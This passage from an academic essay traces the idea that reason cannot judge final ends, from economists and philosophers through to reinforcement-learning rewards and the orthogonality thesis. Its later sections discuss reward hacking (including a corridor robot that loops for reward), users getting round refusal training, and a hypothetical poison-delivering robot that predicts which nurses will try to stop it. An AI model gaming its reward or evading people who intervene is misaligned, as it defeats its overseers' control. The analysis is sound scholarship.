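- The thesis about reason: reason can't assess final ends.

### Five claims and their evidence

Jacobs quotes Friedman's version of the division of labour, in which the formation of wants is "the province of the psychologist". This division is sensible as long as economists can work out a policy's effects without knowing how wants form. It fails when the policy changes what people want, as a ban on cigarette advertising might. Even where the division works, it doesn't imply that economists should hold preferences fixed in their models, because they could borrow a theory of changing wants from psychologists.

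Friedman argued separately that we should judge models by how accurately they predict what they are meant to predict, however unrealistic their assumptions. Jacobs reports that records of what people buy over time rarely conflict with consistent preferences, but that laboratory experiments have found many violations. The records are a weak test, because incomes mostly rose over those periods, which left few chances for inconsistency to show. But the experiments count against the assumption of consistency, not against neutrality. A psychologist who models people as exaggerating small probabilities isn't grading their ends either. To refute neutrality as a modelling choice, someone would have to show that grading ends improves predictions, perhaps because people abandon pointless pursuits sooner than worthwhile ones.

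A good model of smokers' demand doesn't commit anyone to deference to smokers' choices. A health minister could use it to reduce smoking, and a tobacco company to sell more cigarettes. Deference is a moral and political claim, which people defend by appealing to the value of running one's own life or to the bad record of officials who have run other people's lives. It would be harder to defend if people usually regretted their choices and thanked whoever overruled them. It doesn't require scepticism about value judgments, since we could be sure that a man is wasting his life by counting blades of grass and still think that nobody should stop him. Scepticism is also a poor basis for deference, because if nobody can know which value judgments are true, nobody can know that we ought to respect people's choices.

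Sceptics can point out that people have disagreed about values for centuries without finding an agreed way to settle their disagreements. Their opponents can reply that we know it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and that this is more certain than any argument for scepticism. But even a successful argument for scepticism wouldn't quite establish the thesis about reason. Reason might give us grounds to think one end better than another without giving us knowledge, just as someone can bet rationally without knowing which horse will win. The thesis doesn't imply scepticism either, because someone could know that it is wicked to ruin a rival and still deny that it is irrational.

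Bertrand Russell stated the thesis about reason in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), writing that reason means choosing the right means to an end and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Herbert Simon wrote that reason "cannot tell us where to go" and called it a gun for hire. One clear case of an end that is irrational because of its content would refute them both, which is why Parfit's example of a man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays is so important. It is harder to say what would prove them right, because even if their defenders show that a particular criticism of an end is really a criticism of someone's beliefs, means or consistency, somebody may always propose another criticism.

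Simon also argued, more generally, that all reasoning needs premises and that we can't derive a conclusion about what we should do from factual premises alone. He concluded that we must get our final goals from somewhere other than reason.

### What follows from the gap between "is" and "ought"?

Robbins used the same gap to separate economics from ethics. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, accepts that there is a gap but thinks it proves very little. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Charles Pigden, we can't derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, apart from some trivial exceptions. The same is true of any subject, and nobody infers from this that reason can't deal with hedgehogs.

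This is also a good answer to Simon. He could reply that we learn about hedgehogs by looking at them, and ask what the equivalent would be for values. That is a fair question and a reason for scepticism, but this scepticism no longer depends on the logical gap.

The gap doesn't separate economics from ethics either. It means that an economist who begins with only factual premises won't arrive at a value judgment, but she is free to begin with value premises too. She could include "we should try to maintain full employment" in her theory and work out what it implies. Some of its implications may be factual, since if we ought to do something, presumably we can.

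Robbins's other argument came from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that a social scientist could study the means to an end without judging the end. Mongin objects that economic theorists reason about preferences and constraints rather than ends and means, and that this requires more information. Suppose Crusoe wants wood for a fence and for his fires, and doesn't have enough for both. An economist who knows only these two ends can't work out how he should divide the wood. She needs his ranking of every possible combination of fence, fire and wood used up.

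Crusoe is unlikely to be able to recite such a ranking, so the economist has to construct one from what he does tell her. She assumes that his preferences are transitive, and perhaps that they satisfy the independence axiom. Mongin thinks each of these assumptions is arguably a value judgment. She can't answer this objection by warning Crusoe about money pumps, which matter only if he wants to keep his money. The objection is strong against an economist who advises Crusoe, but weaker against one who only predicts what he will do, because she can treat transitivity as a guess about him and drop it if it turns out to be wrong.

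Mongin thinks Robbins could complete his argument only by claiming that reason can't investigate value judgments at all. Robbins comes close when he calls a disagreement about ends a case of "thy blood or mine". The philosopher A. J. Ayer defended a similar view in 1936 with emotivism, the theory that value judgments express feelings and don't state anything true or false. Mongin points out that most philosophers who work on the subject now reject emotivism, and that even its remaining supporters would probably allow some rational discussion of values.

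If Mongin is right, Robbins's apparent rule of method depends on a thesis about reason. In 1891 the economist John Neville Keynes recommended a more modest separation that doesn't depend on such a thesis. He wanted economists to pursue both factual and normative economics but keep them apart. He thought that people who seek knowledge for its own sake usually produce more useful theories than people who start with practical aims.

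Historians disagree about whether economists adopted Robbins's separation. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, says the profession began moving in Robbins's direction with the "new welfare economics" of the late 1930s, whose founders stopped comparing how much satisfaction different people get. Mongin thinks the same school broke with Robbins. Its members relied on the Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Abram Bergson, one of the first to develop the idea, openly called it a "value proposition", and Samuelson insisted in 1947 that economics had room for such work.

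Scarantino and Mongin are both right about different parts of Robbins's programme. The new welfare economists followed Robbins in refusing to add up different people's satisfactions, but they continued to make value judgments as economists. In 1981, Robbins acknowledged the importance of the Pareto principle but assigned it to a separate subject that he called political economy.

### Is a preference a choice or a state of mind?

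Some economists avoid discussing ends by declining to discuss anything in people's minds. The best-known recent defence of this approach is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute three claims to them: that only people's choices are evidence for or against an economic theory, that two theories implying the same choices are really the same theory, and that a theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximization of something. On this view, as on Samuelson's, a preference is just a summary of choices.

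Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory often differs from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but they want to know how the people who used them lived. Similarly, an economist who looks only at choices can treat them as evidence of preferences, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests.

Dietrich and List also argue that preferences are real. Scientists generally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, even things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. The best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept, at least provisionally, that people have them.

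The two approaches differ in practice when several explanations fit the same choices. In Dietrich and List's version of Sen's apple example, a guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but when the large one is gone, she takes the small one. She may be following a rule of politeness or hoping for approval. Her choices fit both explanations, but we could ask her, or see what she does when nobody is watching.

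Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that what she does in private is also a choice. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a related problem for Dietrich and List, who identify mental states largely by the role they play for an agent. The paper argues that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about how people are disposed to respond to their circumstances. If so, the two approaches do not differ sharply as ways of explaining behaviour.

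The difference matters more for a theory of good reasoning. Suppose the hospital planner is deciding between the Hill and Station sites, and asks herself which she prefers. If her preference is only a summary of her choices, the answer is whichever site she is going to pick. She can't use that as a premise, because she hasn't picked yet. Such a preference also can't show that she has reasoned badly. Her choices might form a cycle, but this is a mistake only if she was trying to achieve something or has conflicting attitudes, and a summary of her choices includes neither.

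Hausman's account avoids this problem. If a preference is her evaluation of the sites in light of everything she considers relevant, she can reason from it, act against it, or change it when she realizes she has overlooked something. In a reply to critics, Hausman (2023) still calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable".

Dietrich and List mention the philosopher Samir Okasha, who thinks the behaviourist reading is appropriate when we use decision theory to say how people should choose. The advice would presumably be to make choices that satisfy the axioms. But we would still need to explain why anyone should do so, and Sen's example of the guest shows that we can't always tell from people's choices alone whether they have failed to do so.

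This needn't trouble Gul and Pesendorfer, who want a science of choice, not a guide to reasoning. Their neutrality is a modelling choice. It can't support Russell's thesis, because a theory that leaves out reasoning can't show what reasoning is unable to do.

### Which preferences should a planner respect?

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, says that most economists subscribe to an anti-paternalist ideal. But it is hard to defer to people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given a mug and could then sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups were deciding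 whether to go home with a mug or with money. It seems irrational for the presentation to matter so much, but we can't tell from that which valuation is wrong.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein look to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Reconstructing these choices is called preference purification. It resembles Harsanyi's search for true preferences, but a planner also needs the purified preferences to stay the same however she presents the options.

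Infante and colleagues doubt that reasoning without error would give people fixed preferences. They imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has perfect self-control, never miscalculates, and knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. Unless there is a single correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, SuperReasoner may conclude that neither option is better. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and taking it violates no principle of sound reasoning. We could insist that he form a fixed preference, but he might have to do so arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had that preference all along.

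Savage's change of mind about Allais's lotteries is a real case of the same kind. He noticed that, on his axioms, both of his choices should depend on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, and reversed one of his choices to match. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with the reversal. But Savage now had three conflicting inclinations instead of two, and he settled the conflict by trusting the one he felt surest of. Someone else might have reflected differently, so his final ranking needn't have existed before he reflected.

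Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden conclude that economists who purify preferences are assuming an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a psychological shell, whose consistency nobody has explained. They don't object to a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient might have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She could adjust them to fit expected utility theory to reach a decision, as long as she didn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

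Infante and colleagues included Hausman in their criticism, and he replied. In *‘On the Econ within’*, they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse behavioural welfare economics, but argue that his reply still relies on an inner rational agent. Hausman has one advantage over the economists they criticize, because he thinks people's preferences are only evidence of what is good for them, and evidence can have gaps. The view he rejects, that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer, still has supporters, as *a defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) shows.

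In a 2026 article, Thoma identifies a fallacy in the case for purification. Even if people ought to have precise preferences, it doesn't follow that economists can measure their true welfare precisely. Perhaps the cellist who couldn't rank her two job offers ought to rank them, but we can't infer from this which job she would rank higher or how much better off that job would make her.

Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that "never overrules choice". Roughly, it ranks one option above another only if the person's choices between them don't depend on how they are presented. If someone values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller, the criterion ranks the mug above $2 and below $10, but doesn't rank it against $5. To reduce such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel consider discarding choices made when attention or judgment was impaired, which is again a kind of purification. Sugden would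 rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking what preferences lie behind their choices.

Purification is also not entirely neutral about ends, because a planner who treats the position of the cake as irrelevant has decided that Joe shouldn't care about it. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this is the kind of judgment that Broome said we need before we can call Maurice's preferences consistent. But refusing to purify doesn't commit us to the thesis about reason, since we could leave Joe to choose for himself and still think he has more reason to eat the fruit.

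### Does instrumental reason rest on a norm of its own?

In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), the philosopher Jean Hampton argued that people who reject all norms about ends rely on a norm of the same kind themselves. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who has an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end.
2. This applies to her whether or not she wants to be instrumentally rational.
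3. So the authority of this norm doesn't come from her ends.
4. So we can't reject a norm about which ends to have merely because its authority wouldn't come from the agent's ends.

Suppose Jack wants to quit smoking, knows that he must stop buying cigarettes, and buys another packet. When a friend points this out, he says he has never cared about fitting means to ends. We would still think he was irrational. It wouldn't help to say that he ought to fit means to ends only if he wants to, because he would then need a norm requiring him to act on that want. Consistency raises the same problem. If the planner with circular preferences doesn't mind having them, a thin theorist will still call her irrational, and so must think that transitivity applies to her whatever her ends are.

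A Humean can reply that no norm is involved, because wanting to quit is partly a disposition to do what quitting requires. If Jack never did anything about it, we would conclude that he didn't want to quit. This is partly right, but Jack has asked for medical help, so he does seem to want to quit, and he still buys the packet. If the Humean can't say that Jack is going wrong, thin rationality only describes how people with ends usually behave. Hume may have been content with that, but decision theorists who call circular preferences irrational are not.

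James Dreier gave a better reply in 1997. He accepted that the norm of taking suitable means doesn't depend on our desires, but argued that it has a special status because we couldn't act on any reason without it. He compared someone who lacks it to the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's story, who accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds the rule of inference as another premise. Adding premises never helps, because the tortoise needs the rule to use them. Similarly, giving Jack a further desire to take suitable means wouldn't help if he couldn't already act on his desires.

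This gives the Humean a principled reason to accept a norm about means but none about ends. Nobody could act for reasons if they never fitted means to ends, but people can reason perfectly well while wanting to ruin someone. The means-end norm is also neutral about ends, since Jack could comply with it by giving up the wish to quit. Dreier's argument less clearly covers transitivity, because people with a few circular preferences still act for reasons most of the time.

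A Humean who accepts this reply can no longer say that norms that bind us whatever we want are too mysterious to exist, because she believes in one, the norm of choosing suitable means. She has to explain, for each proposed norm about ends, why we could do without it. But her opponents still have to propose such a norm, because Hampton's argument establishes only the norm about means, and the man who wants to ruin his rival already complies with that.

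## Why can the objective of an AI agent be anything?

Economists study people who already have ends, but engineers who build an artificial agent have to supply its ends. An agent's objective is the reward, utility or goal specification that its designers build or train it to pursue. Most designers adopted the economists' model, which separates what an agent pursues from how it pursues it.

### From Simon to Russell and Norvig

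Herbert Simon, who called reason a gun for hire, helped to found artificial intelligence and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In the late 1950s he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver. Its user described a starting situation, a goal and the permitted moves, and the program searched for moves that would reduce the difference between the situation and the goal. The same search could prove a theorem or solve a puzzle, because the goal was part of the input. Simon's idea of satisficing challenged economists' assumption that people maximize, but his program took goals as given, as their models did.

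*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, became the standard AI textbook, and it centres on a maximizing agent. The agent is rational if it chooses the action it expects to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The measure comes from outside the agent, usually from its designer. Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how satisfied it was with its own performance, but they thought some agents would delude themselves, as people do with sour grapes. Elster used the fable to ask whether the fox's preferences were rational. Russell and Norvig needed only a standard that the agent couldn't lower, and they let the designer choose it.

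### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, using numbers called rewards that measure how well it is doing. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the user has to define the reward function.

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, write it as (S, A, R, T, γ, s₀):

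- S is the set of states the agent can be in, and s₀ is the state it starts in.
- A is the set of actions it can take.
- T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s will lead to state s′.
- R gives the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts for γ times as much as the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. A policy assigns an action to each state. The best policies satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

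V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

Here V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s. To find it, we add the immediate reward for an action to the discounted average value of the states that might come next, weighted by their probabilities. We do this for every action and keep the highest result. This is expected utility spread over time, and γ measures patience, as the discount rate does for Becker and Murphy's smoker.

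### A corridor with five cells

Suppose a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor with five cells, numbered from left to right. It can move one cell left or right, and the walk ends when it reaches cell 1 or cell 5. Its moves never fail, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We first give it a reward of 1 for stepping into cell 1 and nothing for any other move.

An algorithm called value iteration sets every value to 0 and then applies the Bellman equation to each cell until the values stop changing. In the first round, cell 2 gets a value of 1, because a step left from there earns the reward. In the second round, cell 3 gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third, cell 4 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best move from every cell is to step left.

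Now we move the reward to cell 5 and run the same algorithm:

| | Value of cell 2 | Value of cell 3 | Value of cell 4 | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the left end | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Left |
| Reward at the right end | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | Right |

The two policies are mirror images. The calculation is the same whether the robot is carrying medicine to a patient at the left end or poison to a patient at the right end. The calculation also gives us no way to rank the two rewards. The starting cell has a value of 0.9 in both cases. Raising the reward for delivering poison from 1 to 10 would raise the cell's value to 9 in that case, but the robot would still walk right. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) make the general point that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences among policies that the whole reward function represents.

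The algorithm can't detect a designer's mistake either. Suppose we want the robot to reach the left end, so we add a reward of 0.5 for every step left. Walking straight there from cell 3 is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. But the robot can also step left to cell 2, step back to cell 3, and repeat this forever. That earns 0.5 on every second step, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the end. We would call this behavior stupid only because we know we wanted the robot to reach the end. If we also subtracted 0.5 for every step right, the best policy would again be to walk straight there.

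### Why engineers wanted this

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the agent a separate reward signal, as people do when they train a dog with treats. In a narrow sense the agent's goal never changes, since it always maximizes reward. In a broader sense its goal can be almost anything, because the definition doesn't specify what earns the reward. Legg and Hutter chose this approach because building a goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and because their definition had to cover agents that don't understand language and so can't be told what we want.

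Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a DeepMind system that learned to play seven Atari video games, given in advance only the goal of maximizing its score. It beat earlier systems at six of the games and human experts at three. Because the system learned from the score, its designers did not have to write a new theory of good play for each game.

More recent agents often get their objectives in ordinary language. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes systems in which a user states an objective, a language model makes a plan, and other software carries it out. Such a system would be much less useful if it came with a fixed list of ends. Robbins defined economics by scarcity for a similar reason. He wanted one analysis that would apply to potatoes, concerts and wars. Neither he nor the engineers who build these systems needed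 to claim that reason can't assess ends.

### Intelligence without particular ends

Legg and Hutter also built this neutrality into a definition of intelligence. They looked at ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and noticed that many imply some sort of success without specifying the goal. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this as a formula:

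Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Each environment includes its own rewards, so the sum covers a huge range of objectives. Suppose the sum includes both corridors, with many walks in each, and the agent doesn't know which end has the reward. An agent that always walks left does perfectly in one corridor and fails in the other. An agent that tries both ends and then sticks to the one with the reward does well in both, so it scores higher. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess.

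The weights in the definition make some objectives count for more than others. An objective counts for less when it makes the environment more complicated to describe, regardless of whether the objective is good or bad. An environment that rewards curing patients has the same weight as one that rewards poisoning them if the two are equally simple.

The best-known version of this independence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes, "with some caveats", that an agent could have "more or less any final goal" whether it was very intelligent or hardly intelligent at all. The name treats intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, so we can move along one without moving along the other.

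Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at means-end reasoning, according to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014). In *Arguing Orthogonality Published Form*, Stuart Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view of reason and morality, but thinks "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term than "intelligence". The thesis is therefore narrower than it may sound. Someone who agrees with Parfit that it is irrational to be indifferent to agony on Tuesdays could still accept that a very efficient planner might be indifferent to it.

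People who discuss the thesis can easily run together three claims:

- Any objective can be written down.
- An agent with any objective could exist.
- Training is likely to produce agents with arbitrary objectives.

The mathematics of rewards comes closest to establishing that any objective can be written down, but researchers have found exceptions even to that.

### What can't a reward express?

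In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. Abel and colleagues tested a version of it in 2021 by asking whether a designer who has divided an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones can always find a Markov reward function that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

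They proved that she can't. We can illustrate one of their counterexamples with a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms. Each room has a door A and a door B, and either door leads to the other room. The designer wants the robot to use a different door in each room and doesn't mind which. Write AB for the policy of using A in the first room and B in the second. She needs AB and BA both to have higher values than AA and BB. But whatever rewards she assigns,

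V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)

because each side counts every door in every room exactly once. So AB and BA can't both be better than AA and BB.

Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some sets had no suitable reward function. They also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward function exists and, if so, to construct it.

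The designer's problem is that a Markov reward can't depend on the past unless the state records it. She can solve it by including the last door the robot used in its state and rewarding the robot for using a different one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They represent goals as preferences over histories of what an agent observes and does. Under their interpretation, a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and one more, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Utilities then take the form

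u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step. The new axiom says that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). It may make the difference smaller, but it can't reverse it. The designer's preferences about doors violate this, because B is better than A in the second room if the robot has just used A, and worse if it has just used B.

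So anyone who doubts the four axioms has a reason to doubt that rewards can express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this argument about the completeness axiom. No single reward function captures the preferences of the cellist who couldn't rank her two job offers.

Some ordinary instructions violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. One plan delivers 5 parcels a day and uses 10 units, and another delivers 9 and uses 12. The second exceeds the limit, so the robot must choose the first. Now suppose a coin toss each morning determines whether the robot goes out. The first plan then averages 2.5 parcels and 5 units, and the second averages 4.5 parcels and 6 units. Both are within the limit, so the second is now better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar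 example to show that such limits can conflict with independence.

Absolute priorities, like those of the monk who won't risk his vows for a warm cell, violate continuity. Suppose we want a robot never to accept any extra risk of injuring someone, whatever it would gain. If we set the penalty for an injury at 1,000,000, a one-in-a-billion risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.001, so the robot would accept the risk for an extra reward of 0.002. With a larger penalty, it would still accept a small enough risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows how to replace the single reward with two numbers. The agent first compares the options by how likely they are to be safe, and considers the other rewards only to break ties.

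Abel and Ho list several other ways to specify goals that can express more than a Markov reward can, including Simon's satisficing. But the limits on what a Markov reward can express don't restrict what the goal is about. For example, a robot with a single reward can't give absolute priority to either avoiding injuries or causing them.

### Which objectives could agents have, and which will they have?

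Writing down an objective doesn't guarantee that an agent could pursue it well. We solved the Bellman equation for the corridor in three rounds, but no computer could do the same for every state of a city. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, can't be computed at all. Armstrong therefore argues separately in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist both in theory, as AIXI does, and as physical machines.

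The thesis also has some odd exceptions. A thermostat couldn't aim to reduce inflation, because it has no way to represent inflation. An agent whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long if it succeeded. These are why "more or less" belongs in the thesis, but they don't count against the possibility of a very capable agent that wants to poison people.

Whether training is likely to produce such an agent is a separate question. Tarsney treats the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of giving agents the right values as different premises in the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them those values. In his model, he draws utility functions at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He does this to represent our ignorance about an agent's final goals, not to estimate how often engineers will end up with each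 one.

The corridor example shows why the mathematics can't settle this. Suppose that during training we always put both the reward and a lamp at the left end. The robot might learn to go left, or to go to the lamp. Both policies earn the maximum reward in training, so we can't use the Bellman equation to choose between them. To find out which one the robot had learned, we would have to move the lamp and see where the robot went.

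## Do the objections to thin rationality carry over to AI?

The corridor robot maximizes expected reward because its designers chose an algorithm that does. According to a well-known argument, any sufficiently capable AI system would end up behaving like a maximizer, however its designers built it. If so, predictions about advanced AI hardly depend on whether reason requires agents to obey the axioms of utility theory, since these systems will obey them anyway.

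Critics of the maximizing model could be claiming that it describes AI systems badly, or that designers shouldn't use it as their standard. These claims need different evidence. An experiment could show that language models have circular preferences, but designers would still need other grounds for deciding whether to train those preferences out.

### Must a capable system maximize expected utility?

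Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, as in a money pump.
2. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and competent agents don't accept such trades.
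3. So advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

People who argue this way often claim that "coherence theorems" prove the first step. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems they cite and reported in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can take money from someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it implies that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid policies that are worse than some alternative. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

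Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend for AI agents. Suppose the hospital planner hands her search for a site to a software agent that has no preference between Hill and Station, even when Hill comes with $500. The rule that protected her from the broker, never to accept an option worse than one already turned down, also protects the agent. Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can see which trades are coming. For example, suppose the agent has traded Hill plus $500 for Station, and the rule now stops it from taking Hill alone. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Hill alone to Station. But then both possible results of the first trade would be worse than Hill plus $500, so an agent that looked ahead would have refused that trade.

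Thornley concedes a small theorem that a reader of his post offered. If an agent has a price for switching between any two outcomes, and nobody can make money from it by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences don't form a cycle. But Thornley points out that avoiding cycles requires much less than maximizing expected utility.

Bales finds the gap in the argument for continuity instead. He wants to predict what AI systems will do, so he treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and he suspects that a money pump for completeness works on that reading. But nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose a robot gives absolute priority to avoiding injuries. It will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of injuring someone, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be a bad bargain, but each penny buys a lower risk of injury, so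 the robot hasn't accepted a sure loss.

He also doubts that competent agents avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle. Suppose Alice ranks three plans ZXY from best to worst, Bob ranks them XYZ, and Carol ranks them YZX. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards may keep voting this way because hardly anyone could exploit the cycle. A trader would have to know the board's preferences and control the right goods, and a dishonest trader could lie instead.

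Removing every inconsistency also has drawbacks. Exact maximization takes too much computation when an agent describes the world in detail. The developers might also protect the system's money better by improving its judgment of investments than by removing every inconsistency.

Bales still expects some pressure toward consistency, especially in situations that a system often faces or where others might exploit it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. This pressure is probably real, but knowing about it doesn't help much in predicting behaviour, because even an agent that does nothing maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else.

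A system that violates the axioms isn't necessarily safe either. It might be unable to rank two ways of poisoning a patient, which violates completeness, but still prefer both to leaving the patient alone.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The case for AI risk usually combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the prediction that AI will become far more intelligent than people. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. In the orthogonality thesis, it refers to skill in choosing means to an end. The prediction relies on a general notion of intelligence that covers whatever people can do with their minds, including asking whether their goals are worth pursuing.

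Defenders of the argument could use the thin notion throughout, but they would then have to show that skill in choosing means is enough to make a system dangerous. If they use the general notion, they have to show that a system able to assess its goals could keep a terrible one.

They can reply that a system might understand reasons about ends without being moved by them. Suppose we give the robot that delivers poison an excellent model of what people think about right and wrong, so that it can explain why poisoning is wrong better than most of us could. Its reward still comes from delivering the poison, so it uses its moral knowledge, like its map of the corridor, to make the delivery. It might use that knowledge to predict which nurses will try to stop it.

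The nurses would be in the same danger whether or not we said the robot understood. Someone could object that it doesn't, because nobody can fully grasp a reason without being moved by it at least a little, and perhaps that's right.

The general notion would be reassuring if the training that makes a system powerful also made it respond to reasons about ends. Whether it does depends on how AI systems develop, so we can't settle the question by defining "intelligence" or "rational" in a particular way.

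### Can knowledge and values come apart?

Heylighen makes a claim of this kind in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), objecting that classical decision theory simply assumes that an agent's knowledge is independent of its values. The Bellman equation, for example, let us move the corridor robot's reward without changing the rest of the model. Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both an evaluation and a prediction that the berry will make the animal ill.

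Heylighen thinks that an intelligent agent also needs values to know what to ignore. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate every possibility in either case. In Heylighen's view, language models can answer without doing so because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and have absorbed human values along the way. He says that a model asked to maximize paperclip production would never suggest making paperclips out of people.

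Heylighen is right that no agent could plan by listing every possibility. But an agent can know what is relevant to its ends without having decent ends. A poisoner, for example, has to notice an unlocked cabinet and ignore the colour of the walls. Knowledge and values could be thoroughly mixed even in a system with bad values.

His own recommendations suggest that people can use a language model's knowledge for bad ends. He wants developers to train models to refuse requests for help with making bombs, and accepts that users may find ways around the training. When they do, the model helps with something that most of the people who wrote its training text would condemn. Models can also go wrong without a malicious user. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that current models engage in reward hacking, earning reward in ways their designers didn't intend,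 as the corridor robot did by stepping back and forth.

So Heylighen's argument works better as an account of which values training tends to produce. A model trained on human writing may well be more likely to have ordinary human values than values picked at random. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with that, because it concerns only which goals an intelligent agent could have.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

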